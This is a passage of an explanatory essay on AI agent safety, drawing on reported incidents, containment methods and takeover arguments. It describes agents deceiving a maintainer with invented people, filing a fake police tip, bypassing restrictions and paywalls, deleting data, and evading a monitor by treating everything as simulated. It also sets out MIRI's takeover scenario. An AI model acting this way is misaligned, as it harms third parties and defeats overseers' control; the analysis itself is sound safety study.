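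A maintainer refused the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within about an hour. Their investigation found no harm to anyone, though a few actions had limited, contained effects. AISI admits that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

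AISI cannot say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or how far they thought the scenario was fictional. It describes the evidence so far as mixed. Neither possibility would be very reassuring, because an agent that knows the maintainer is real and invents people to deceive him is dishonest, and an agent that thinks he is a character in an exercise can do him the same harm.

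### A police tip and a practice form

In the hacking exercises, the models had at least been instructed to attack something. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed less serious cases, some of which involved only filling in web pages. AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour: exploiting basic coding flaws, submitting forms, getting around requirements for tokens or fees, and using short web addresses to evade other limits.

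Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", and left the name and contact fields blank. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms.

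It is unclear whether the model believed the police site was real. Inventing a witness would have been appropriate if the form were also part of an invented example task, but this form was live. The site marked the tip as spam, so detectives never received it. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay the department called unacceptable.

Mint reports that Anthropic asked an unreleased model to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice version failed to open, or closed by accident, the model went to the real website and submitted the real form. This incident may be connected with one in The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, which reports, citing Bloomberg, that Claude agents submitted 20 visa applications through a US State Department form. All 20 were incomplete,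 and officials did not process them.

It is also unclear how the model understood the real form. It may have taken the government's site for another practice version, or it may have treated the difference as unimportant. The practice form was safe only because of its address, and the model changed the address when the original stopped working. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that Anthropic calls most of the October cases "persistence", which means working around a restriction instead of stopping when the model cannot complete its task as given.

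Anthropic said the October cases had minimal real-world impact. It switched off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. The White House began requiring AI companies to notify the organisations affected.

### Badly run tests or unreliable agents

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames how companies organise their tests. It calls the four hacking cases "a problem in the evaluation supply chain" and argues that the places where developers deliberately remove a model's restraints are less well controlled than anyone had assumed. This view has good support. One contractor had built all four exercises, and they would have done no damage if somebody had checked the internet connection. The models had been told to break into something and given false information about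 where they were, and in several cases they could no longer complete their task. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and says the filters on its public products would have blocked the three cases it studied in depth.

The cases also look rare. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 runs, and its second covered 481 million records of many kinds without finding anything else as serious. But most of those records cannot have combined an open internet connection with a task that had become impossible, so they are weak evidence of how models behave when both occur. The second search also relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million records picked out by an automatic first stage. When Anthropic tried a separate monitoring system on the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything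 as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 per cent. The second search could detect at least some incidents of this kind, since it found all four known cases again.

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, emphasises the agents' conduct. Models broke through their boundaries and acted on real systems without specific authorisation. Opus 4.7's behaviour is the best evidence for this reading, because a false belief that the company was simulated cannot explain it. Mythos 5's replays also support the reading, since stronger evidence that the internet was real changed what the model wrote much more than what it did.

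The October cases weaken the argument that hacking exercises are unlike other work, since no one had asked those models to attack anything. However, they took place during a company's internal work, as did another case that Mint describes, in which Claude got past a paywall to obtain aggregate voter counts from Georgia for a statistics project. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the catalogue begun for its Frontier Risk Report, now lists 44 cases, 25 of which involve elements of both overreach and deception. Neither the catalogue nor the report can show how often such cases happen.

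The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use, and the first reading is right on that point. They are much better evidence against the assumption that a model will behave well as long as it can tell real systems from tests. In the replays, clear statements about permission changed the models' behaviour far more than signs that a system was real, but most real websites have no notice saying that they are outside an agent's task.

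Newer models seem to do better. In a simulated hacking exercise that Anthropic built so that the only solution lay outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In simulated software work that the models could not finish without testing the limits of their isolated computer, Mythos 5 tried to cross those limits in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent, and Mythos 5.1 in none. An automated examiner was trying to provoke bad behaviour, at least in the hacking exercise, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

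In that exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Some clues were hard to avoid, such as the style of messages from supposed colleagues, which a language model had written. Anthropic does not know how far the results apply to real systems. A more convincing test would need surroundings that these models could not distinguish from real ones, and the easiest way to provide that is by connecting the test to the real internet.

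## Ways to limit what an agent can do, and what each one costs

Anthropic's models could not have broken into anyone's systems if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as described in the instructions. Many proposals for making agents safer similarly give real work one of the properties that make chess harmless. Permissions limit which actions an agent can take, short tasks give the work a definite end, and penalties for side effects keep the consequences small. Another proposal is to limit how hard the agent pursues its objective, on the assumption that the objective is incomplete.

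### Permissions and isolation

Security engineers follow the principle of *least privilege*, giving a program only the access its task requires. They combine it with *isolation*, running the program where its commands cannot reach anything else. An agent that answers questions about the shop's stock might be able to read the stock list but have no payment card and no way to change the records.

These limits work whatever the agent is trying to do, because software outside the model enforces them. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary of comments sent to the US standards agency NIST, lists several companies and industry bodies that want at least one such layer outside the model. One filing cites attacks that get past models' own defences more than 90 per cent of the time. External limits also don't weaken during a run, whereas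 a reminder of the permitted scope lost much of its effect on Claude Mythos 5 within three turns.

On 1 May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and five partner agencies published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In one of their scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at launch. An attacker who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because every action is logged under the trusted agent's identity.

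The agencies recommend checking permission at each request, issuing credentials that expire when the job ends, and forbidding agents to change their own privileges. They also recommend running agents in environments where the logs are read-only to them, so that an agent cannot alter the record of its actions, just as no move in chess can alter the record of the game.

Permissions fail when they allow a harmful action. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs software updates can write to any file. Someone outside the IT group asks it to apply a security patch and tidy up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* makes the general point that permission to use a tool doesn't authorise every use of it.

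A list of approved websites has the same weakness. A list that let OpenAI's research agent read Medicare statistics would have included the portal it broke into.

Isolation fails when it has gaps or when the agent's work extends beyond the isolated machine. In November 2026, NIST published the findings of a workshop on AI incidents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants warned that cutting off one computer may not contain an agent that has access to many connected services. The agent's operator would also have to cancel its credentials.

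Other people hold some of the necessary controls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) compares systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share rules, and open environments with no central authority. With each step from the first kind to the last, more of the controls are out of the hands of the organisation that deployed the agent. The shop's owner can cancel the agent's password, but cannot undo what a supplier's agent has done in response to emails from the shop's agent.

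### Human approval

AlphaZero can try a move on an internal copy of the board before playing it. For an agent acting in the real world, human approval is a rough substitute, because a person considers what an action will do before it happens. The agencies recommend it for actions where a mistake would be serious, such as resetting a system, sending data out of a network or deleting critical records. They say designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Claude Opus 4.7 illustrates the risk of leaving that decision to the agent, since it often described itself as authorised to attack a company when nobody had authorised it.

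Approval takes time. If the shop's agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each check takes 30 seconds, checking them all would take almost 17 hours. If only 2 per cent of the actions need approval, the owner can check them in 20 minutes. That saving depends on sorting the actions correctly beforehand, and the agencies suggest sorting them by likely impact and reversibility. But sorting actions one by one would not have caught the leak of the shop's customer records, because every step looked routine.

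### The definition of a control incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of AI because a recent executive order requires the term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

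NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an *SI control incident* as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The compromised safeguards must define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight, and they may be explicit or implicit. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

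The attack on Hugging Face fits this definition, because nobody had told OpenAI's agents to break into another company. If a stranger had planted the instruction on a web page, the same break-in would have been a cybersecurity incident but not primarily a control incident. The AI system itself is the source of a control incident, so the harm need not involve computers. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and movements of machinery.

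Andrew's gym booking is harder to classify. His assistant broke the gym's limits, but Andrew was the operator and had set none of his own. The booking counts only if his question about the waiting list implied a limit, such as not removing other people. Most people would say it did, but software cannot enforce a limit that nobody has written down.

The practices therefore combine technical controls with clear instructions about a task's scope and restrictions. When designing controls, operators should assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes later steps, such as planting markers that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area and setting a shutdown policy in case a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. Before restarting the agents, operators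 should check that every layer of containment works.

Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims exposed. One of the ten practices is for organisations to coordinate with affected parties, but all ten are voluntary.

### Short tasks and the cauldron

An operator can give an agent one small task with a deadline and a fresh start afterwards. This imitates a chess game, since AlphaZero's objective covers nothing after the game ends. In the earlier worked example, an agent had no reason to interfere with its off switch over 100 steps but a strong reason over 10,000. If the shop's owner replaced a year-long assignment with separate daily ones, each scored only on that day's results, no single assignment would be long enough to make interference worthwhile.

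An agent may have a reason to keep working endlessly on a task that sounds small. Nate Soares, then the executive director of MIRI, illustrated this with the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom has to fill a cauldron with water. Suppose the broom's score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. Capping the score at 1 doesn't limit the broom's effort, because the broom maximises its *expected* score, which is the probability that the cauldron is full. If it is 99.9 per cent sure, another bucket might raise that to 99.91 per cent, since the cauldron could have a leak. The score doesn't penalise extra buckets, so the broom keeps fetching them. It also has a reason to resist anyone who tries to stop it before it is certain.

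The apprentice could subtract 0.001 points from the broom's score for each bucket it fetches. The broom would then stop once another bucket added less than 0.1 percentage points to the probability of success. But this penalty is as incomplete as the original objective, because it covers only buckets. The broom could still lay a hose or lock the apprentice out without losing points, and he would have to think of each such action and set a penalty for it.

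A time limit enforced from outside is more dependable, because it ends the run regardless of what the broom's score rewards. But the run's effects can continue. An agent can start a program that keeps running after the agent stops, or leave something for the next agent to find, as one did in AISI's tests. A fresh start requires removing everything the previous run left behind, which is one reason to use each computer only once, as NIST, NSA and CISA recommend.

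Short tasks also remove the benefits of planning ahead. The tool in the earlier example cost 20 units, raised earnings by 1 per cent and paid for itself after 2,000 steps. An agent that starts afresh every 1,000 steps would never buy it, and over 10,000 steps the owner would miss a net gain of 80 units. The owner could make such purchases instead, but would then be doing some of the work the agent was supposed to take over.

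An agent scored only on today's sales might also offer a discount this evening that ruins tomorrow's sales. The owner could prevent this by adding points for the state of the shop at closing time. But those points would be another proxy, this time for everything that happens later, and they would again give the agent an incentive to take the future into account.

### Drexler's bounded services

The engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea of bounded tasks furthest, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people could get the benefits of very capable AI without building a single, very capable agent. Developers could instead build a growing range of services, each delivering a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. Some services would design and test new ones, so even AI research could be largely automated without any one system improving itself in pursuit of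 its own long-term goal.

At the shop, one service might forecast demand, another draft emails, and a third check the drafts for legal problems. The owner would read the results and decide what to do. The argument about long horizons would then mostly not apply, because none of the services has the goal of raising sales over the year.

The main objection is that somebody has to connect the services. If the owner does it, the owner still has a demanding job, which businesses often buy agents to avoid. If a program chooses which service to call next in order to raise sales over the year, that program is a long-term agent made of short-term parts. Drexler argued that people don't have to build agents out of services, not that they couldn't.

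Bounded tasks combined in another way in the Hugging Face attack, where hundreds of agents, each with its own small task, joined a common effort. Drexler thought developers could prevent AI systems from colluding by giving them different knowledge and roles and restricting their communication. Most of OpenAI's agents ran on the same model, and the agents had found a way to exchange messages, so the attack doesn't refute his proposal. It does show that giving an agent a narrow task is not enough if it can reach other agents and the internet.

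### Penalties for side effects

A chess move changes only the board. Some researchers have tried to limit the effects of real-world agents in a similar way, by subtracting points when an agent makes changes its task didn't require. This approach is attractive because designers would not have to list everything worth protecting.

In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a measure called *relative reachability*. It compares the situations an agent can still bring about with those it could have brought about if it had done nothing. An agent that breaks a vase loses points because it can no longer reach any situation in which the vase is whole. It loses far fewer points for moving the vase, because it can put the vase back.

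*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner and colleagues developed, applies a similar idea to goals. Designers choose *n* auxiliary goals, which can be random and needn't have anything to do with the task. In a simple version, the agent's score for taking action *a* in situation *s* is

R(s, a) − λ × (1/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the ordinary reward for the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal *i* after taking the action, and Qᵢ(s, ∅) is how well it could do after doing nothing for one step. The formula averages the difference between these two values over all the auxiliary goals and multiplies the result by λ, which sets how much side effects count.

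Suppose the shop's agent could obtain an administrator's password, which would raise its attainable score on one auxiliary goal from 5 to 9 and on another from 4 to 6. The scores change by 4 and 2, an average of 3, so with λ = 2 the penalty is 6. The agent takes the password only if doing so adds more than 6 to the ordinary reward. Relative reachability penalises only lost possibilities, but this formula also penalises gains, so it discourages an agent from acquiring power.

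Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports tests on small grids and in more complex worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a set of rules by which patterns of cells grow and die. Agents in the more complex worlds completed their tasks and avoided many side effects, even with one random auxiliary goal. But all of these worlds are closed, and doing nothing in them is clearly defined and harmless, whereas doing nothing at the shop leaves customers without replies.

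The choice of comparison can lead an agent to undo its own work. Krakovna and colleagues imagined an agent that is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the penalty compares the world with one in which the agent never acted, the agent can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to reduce the penalty, because the vase breaks in the comparison world. Turner's formula avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

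But the formula measures only what the agent itself could achieve. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that an agent could build a second agent to do the work and to keep the first agent's abilities where they would have been anyway. The first agent might be penalized for building its helper, but the helper could then change the world to any extent without adding to the penalty. Current systems can already delegate work. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a chess engine to choose its moves, and many agents can start sub-agents.

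The penalty also discourages large effects that people want. An owner who asks the agent to double sales wants a large change in the shop's money, customers and suppliers. If λ is high, the agent will do very little, but if it is too low, the agent will accept harmful side effects whenever they bring in enough sales. Somebody has to find a value in between, possibly by trial and error in a real shop.

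### Quantilizers

When an objective is incomplete, the action with the highest score is often one that exploits the omission. Designers can instead have the agent accept any plan that is good enough, which economists call *satisficing*. This does not rule out extreme plans, because they are good enough too. A satisficing agent might even build a second agent that maximises the score, since that would easily meet the target.

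Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more careful version, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Her *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under ordinary behaviour. For the shop, it might describe what human managers do. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of them at random, weighted by their probability in the base distribution. With *q* = 1, it imitates the managers. As *q* approaches 0, its choice approaches the highest-scoring action that any manager might take.

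The guarantee follows from the way it chooses. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, gives the proof in a few lines. If ordinary behaviour includes action *a* with probability D(a), the quantilizer's probability Q(a) is at most D(a)/q, because it discards the other actions and scales up what remains. If h(a) is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, then

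Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) h(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour. If losing the shop counts as a harm of 1 and an ordinary decision has an expected harm of 0.001, then with q = 0.1 the limit is 0.001/0.1 = 0.01.

This limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. If managers choose to sell the customers' records in one decision out of 10,000, the quantilizer will do so at most once in 1,000 decisions. An agent that maximised sales would do so every time if that action scored highest. Taylor also showed that no other method with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score.

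The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If managers often do something harmful, the quantilizer may do it more often. If the base is uniform, meaning every possible outcome is equally likely, an extreme plan doesn't count as unusual. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* analyses quantilizers with a uniform base, among other methods.

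The guarantee also requires that the effects left out of the score are harms, or at least that their benefits have a known ceiling. *When to use quantilization* explains why. Suppose that 1 per cent of the time managers take an action that does 100 units of unmeasured good, and another 1 per cent of the time they take one that does 100 units of unmeasured harm. These cancel out on average, so ordinary behaviour looks safe. But if only the harmful action ranks in the top tenth, the quantilizer will take it up to 10 per cent of the time and never take the good one, for an expected loss of up to 10 units. If the effects were a million units each, the expected loss could reach 100,000, so it has no general limit.

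Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks with flawed scores. In one, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its score rewarded leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise the score fell over. The other two involved a car in a valley and a pinball game. The quantilizers beat the maximising agents in all three. Compared with simply imitating people, they did much better in the robot task, with q = 0.01, but somewhat worse in the car and pinball tasks. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball. The experiments were small, so they don't settle how quantilizers would perform in general, but most of the safety in these tests seems to have come from imitating people.

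*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to false rewards. In the simplest case, an agent visits every state, picks one at random from those that gave a high reward, and stays there. If few states give false rewards, the agent usually ends up in a good state. But visiting every state is only reasonable when none of them does lasting harm, as in a simulator.

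### Why the guarantee weakens over many steps

The limit of 1/q applies to a single choice. If a quantilizer makes a fresh choice at every step, it can multiply the probability of each action by up to 1/q, so over *n* steps it can multiply the probability of a particular sequence by up to

(1/q)ⁿ

Suppose a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, each of which a manager takes once in 1,000 times. If the choices are independent, managers cause the disaster once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 may take each action once in 100 times, and so cause the disaster once in a million attempts, which is 1,000 times as often. If the disaster takes ten steps, the multiplier rises to ten billion. An ordinary harm of 0.001 then gives a limit of ten million, on a scale where 1 means losing the shop. The quantilizer may do far less harm than that, but the theorem's limit is too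 high to rule out losing the shop.

A designer can keep the original limit by having the agent choose once among whole plans instead of at every step, but this leaves much less room for improvement. If the agent spreads an overall multiplier of 10 evenly over 100 steps, it can multiply the probability of its chosen action by only about 1.023 at each step. It can therefore discard only the worst 2.3 per cent of the options each time, and will behave almost exactly like a manager.

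*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to problems with many steps by treating the unknown harm as a penalty in the reward. It gives an efficient way to compute the best policy, which is not much harder than ordinary optimisation. But it requires a finite set of states and known rules for moving between them, which nobody can supply for the shop.

Developers of language models have used a looser method based on the same idea. They train a model to earn rewards but penalise it for moving too far from a base model that predicts what people would write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty can become unreliable for an advanced agent. In an unfamiliar situation, the base model must assign some probability to behaviour that no trusted person would choose, so the agent can adopt that behaviour for a modest penalty.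 The same weakness would affect a quantilizer whose base distribution is a learned prediction of what managers do. Cohen and colleagues accept that systems at the time were too weak to fail in exactly this way, but they found some supporting evidence when they trained a language model.

### What the limits cost

A quantilizer's guarantee is strong only while the agent does things that people already do fairly often. Suppose the best way to save the shop is a plan that managers would think of once in a million times. To have a good chance of choosing it, the agent needs a *q* of about one in a million, which raises the limit on expected harm from 0.01 to 1,000. AlphaZero became better than any earlier program partly by playing moves that experts would have rejected, and nobody needed to limit those moves because the worst result was a lost game.

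The other methods have the same difficulty, which is why AISI connected its agents to the internet. An agent that must wait for approval cannot work overnight, and one that forgets everything each evening cannot build a relationship with a supplier. The May guidance openly accepts such losses and advises organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices mature.

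Limiting an agent sometimes only slightly reduces the number of tasks it completes. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that protects an agent from instructions that attackers hide in emails and web pages. One model turns the user's request into a short program before any emails or web pages can influence it. A second model reads the untrusted text but cannot use any tools, and ordinary software checks each action against a set of rules. The protected agent completed 77 per cent of a set of office, banking and travel tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected one.

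Losing seven percentage points seems reasonable in exchange for a strong guarantee, but the guarantee covers only attacks by outsiders, not the agent's own bad choices. The average also doesn't show which tasks the agent could no longer complete. CaMeL has trouble when the right action depends on something the agent hasn't read yet, as when a user asks it to do whatever a colleague's email requests. An attacker could exploit that kind of request, but a busy user would also like to make it.

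## How large the danger is: the case for catastrophe and the case against

How much usefulness people should give up for safer agents depends on how bad the failures could be. People who warn about AI agents make claims about this that vary widely in strength, and they sometimes use evidence for a modest claim to support a much stronger one.

### Accidents, large accidents and takeover

The most modest claim is that agents in open environments cause kinds of accidents that game-playing programs could not. Beyond the six steps of the argument, this requires only that someone give an agent real access and that the agent use an option its operator did not foresee. Andrew's gym booking is enough to establish the claim, if his account is accurate.

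The claim that these accidents can be large is stronger, because it also requires the agent to have access to something valuable and enough time before anyone stops it. The agent doesn't need a long-term plan or unusual intelligence. Suppose the shop's agent misreads a policy and gives 50 customers an hour a $20 refund they aren't owed. If the owner notices after 60 hours, the loss is $60,000. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistake, so 1,000 shops using it could lose $60 million over the same weekend.

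The strongest claim is that a capable agent with the wrong goals could permanently take control away from people. For that to happen, the agent would also need a goal far-reaching enough that control would help achieve it. It would have to defeat the people, companies, governments and other AI systems that would resist it, and then keep control.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report from Apollo Research, distinguishes two ways a danger can be large. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard the harm is to interrupt. The runaway refunds are severe for the shops, but a bank can end them by blocking a card. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends automatic circuit breakers for manageable accidents and gradually escalating measures for manageable adversarial cases. Neither measure would help after an irreversible takeover,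 so even a small chance of one deserves attention.

### What users have reported

The most systematic count of incidents outside company tests comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research group that AISI funded for this work. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for posts that included a screenshot or a shared conversation with an AI system. They looked for *scheming*, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as openly ignoring an instruction.

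The search returned 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9. A 5 meant that the evidence was clear and that an ordinary mistake was the less plausible explanation for it. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more, and merging those about the same event left 698 incidents.

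Most of these incidents only just qualified, with 516 scoring 5 and 152 scoring 6. Another 29 scored 7, one scored 8, and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. In a lower-scoring case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. Another agent lost access to a chat service and took over a second agent's account to keep posting.

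Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general 1.3-fold, so more talk about AI can't fully explain the rise. But companies released several agents more capable than earlier ones in those months, and OpenClaw appeared. The researchers cannot tell whether agents became more likely to misbehave, people used them more, or users got better at reporting problems. They would need to know how many times agents ran without incident, which posts on X don't show.

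The scoring is another weakness. On 52 test posts, Opus 4.6 agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly more closely than the experts agreed with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). That is reassuring about typical posts, but the test is too small to measure rare errors, which matter when genuine cases are this scarce. If the model wrongly passed one irrelevant post in 500, more than 360 of the 895 would be false.

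Other biases make the count too low. Many people who see an agent misbehave never post about it, and employers often forbid their staff to share such material. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true rate is almost certainly higher than the rate in their data.

Most of the harms were minor or easy to repair, but a few were serious. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, deleted a system holding two and a half years of students' work. Google's Antigravity, told to clear a cache, erased an entire drive that included years of photographs. An agent managing a cryptocurrency fund sent a stranger about $270,000 in tokens, far more than the stranger had asked for. At Amazon's cloud business, an agent deleted and rebuilt part of a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

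Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that incompetence may explain these cases better than scheming does. That would weaken these cases as evidence for the takeover claim, which concerns agents that skilfully pursue the wrong goal. It matters much less for the claim about large accidents, because the photographs are lost under either explanation. So far, though, the large accidents have usually been disasters for only one company or one user.

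Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the observatory counted more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June, and over 1,600 since the start of the year. The July figure is close to the 319 counted in the month to 12 March. If the observatory kept the same method, the monthly number fell in the spring and then recovered. OpenAI also disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and the news may have made people more likely to post about their own agents.

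There are signs that the incidents are becoming more serious. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an international incident database, mentions worsening deception. *"Потеря контроля" над ИИ* (2026), in the Russian magazine Profile, reports that most cases caused no catastrophic damage but that the share of serious ones is rising. That share is more informative than the monthly total because it depends less on how many people use agents, though it still depends on which cases people think are worth posting.

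### MIRI's argument for catastrophe

None of these incidents comes close to a takeover, so the case for the strongest claim has to rest mainly on argument. MIRI's *The Problem* makes the starkest version of that case, about *artificial superintelligence* (ASI), meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively in the near term.

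MIRI first argues that AI progress won't stop at the human level, because computers are faster than brains and developers can enlarge and redesign AI systems far more easily than evolution can redesign people. It then argues that an AI beyond that level would pursue its goals relentlessly, because long tasks run into unexpected obstacles and only a system that keeps finding ways around them will finish. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which never goes easy on an opponent and immediately finds a new plan when the old one fails. A superintelligent AI with this disposition would treat a person trying to switch it off as another obstacle.

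The next step in the argument is that the goals would be wrong. Developers shape a model's behaviour in training, but they cannot choose or verify the goals that form inside it. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants and produced people who like sweet and fatty food. Those tastes once led people to good nutrition and now lead them to junk food.

Developers also could not count on correcting an ASI's goals by trial and error, since it could behave well until it had a real chance to take over. MIRI compares testing it beforehand to judging whether someone would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

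Finally, MIRI argues that the ASI would win. It would want resources, because they help with almost any goal, and it would want to prevent people from building a rival. MIRI imagines the ASI as at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people do, so that one week of their work equals nearly 200 years of ours. MIRI accepts that physical experiments would slow the ASI down, but expects it to work like the designers of space probes, who plan and simulate carefully because every real test is expensive.

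Suppose extinction requires that someone builds an ASI, that it pursues goals relentlessly, that those goals are wrong, and that people fail to stop it. For the probability of extinction to exceed 90 per cent, each step, given the ones before it, would need a probability of more than 97 per cent on average. Other people who take the danger seriously give lower or wider estimates. MIRI itself quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as suggesting 10 per cent over 20 years on one occasion and more than 50 per cent on another. In 2023 Jan Leike, who was then leading OpenAI's team on aligning superintelligence, gave a range of 10 to 90 per cent.

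### Where the argument leans on chess

A reader commenting on *Chess bots do not have goals* pointed out that MIRI uses Stockfish only to illustrate how relentless an ASI would be in the real world. The author replied that all AI trains in narrow domains to some extent, because nobody can build a training environment as complex as the world.

The behavior of agents in 2026 partly supports each side. They were very persistent in working around obstacles, but in Anthropic's replays one of them always gave up once it had permission to end a broken task. No such permission would make Stockfish play less hard against an opponent. MIRI would expect this difference to shrink as agents take on longer tasks, which require more persistence. That is plausible, but a system can be persistent in its work and still stop when told to, and the chess comparison does not show whether developers will get systems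 that do.

MIRI's essay *The Problem* also uses games as evidence that machines overtake people quickly. Go programs went from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one in about a year. The essay generalises that AI vastly outstrips people at a skill as soon as it has the skill at all, or very soon afterwards. On LessWrong, one reader disputed this for Go, chess, mathematics and essay writing, among other things, and a defender of the essay conceded that the wording was "decidedly hyperbolic". Chess is a clear counterexample, because programs reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not match the world champion until 1997 (Grace, 2022, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*). A gap of 40 years would give people much more time to respond than a gap of one year.

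The claim that people would lose rests mostly on a comparison with chess. MIRI quotes Russell's remark that "the world is a larger chess board", on which machines may one day make better moves than people. But chess players start with equal forces, while people would start with control of the power stations, the factories and the armies. MIRI answers that real life is harder for the weaker side than chess is, because a superintelligent opponent has far more ways to attack and people cannot anticipate them all. This is a good reason to doubt that defenders could prepare for every attack, but it doesn't show how large an advantage in intelligence would have to be to outweigh the advantages people start with.

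### Bengio's alternative to superintelligent agents

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors also think superintelligent agents could be catastrophic, but they attribute the danger to agency rather than intelligence itself. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose a *Scientist AI* that would explain observations and answer questions instead of acting in the world. They would use it, among other things, to help people build even smarter AI safely, a job they consider particularly dangerous to give to agents.

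Even a system that only answers questions could learn to influence events. Suppose the shop's owner uses one to predict whether a supplier will go bankrupt, and trains it by rewarding predictions that come true. If the supplier's customers hear that the system has predicted bankruptcy, they may cancel their orders and cause the bankruptcy. Training would then reward the system for self-fulfilling predictions.

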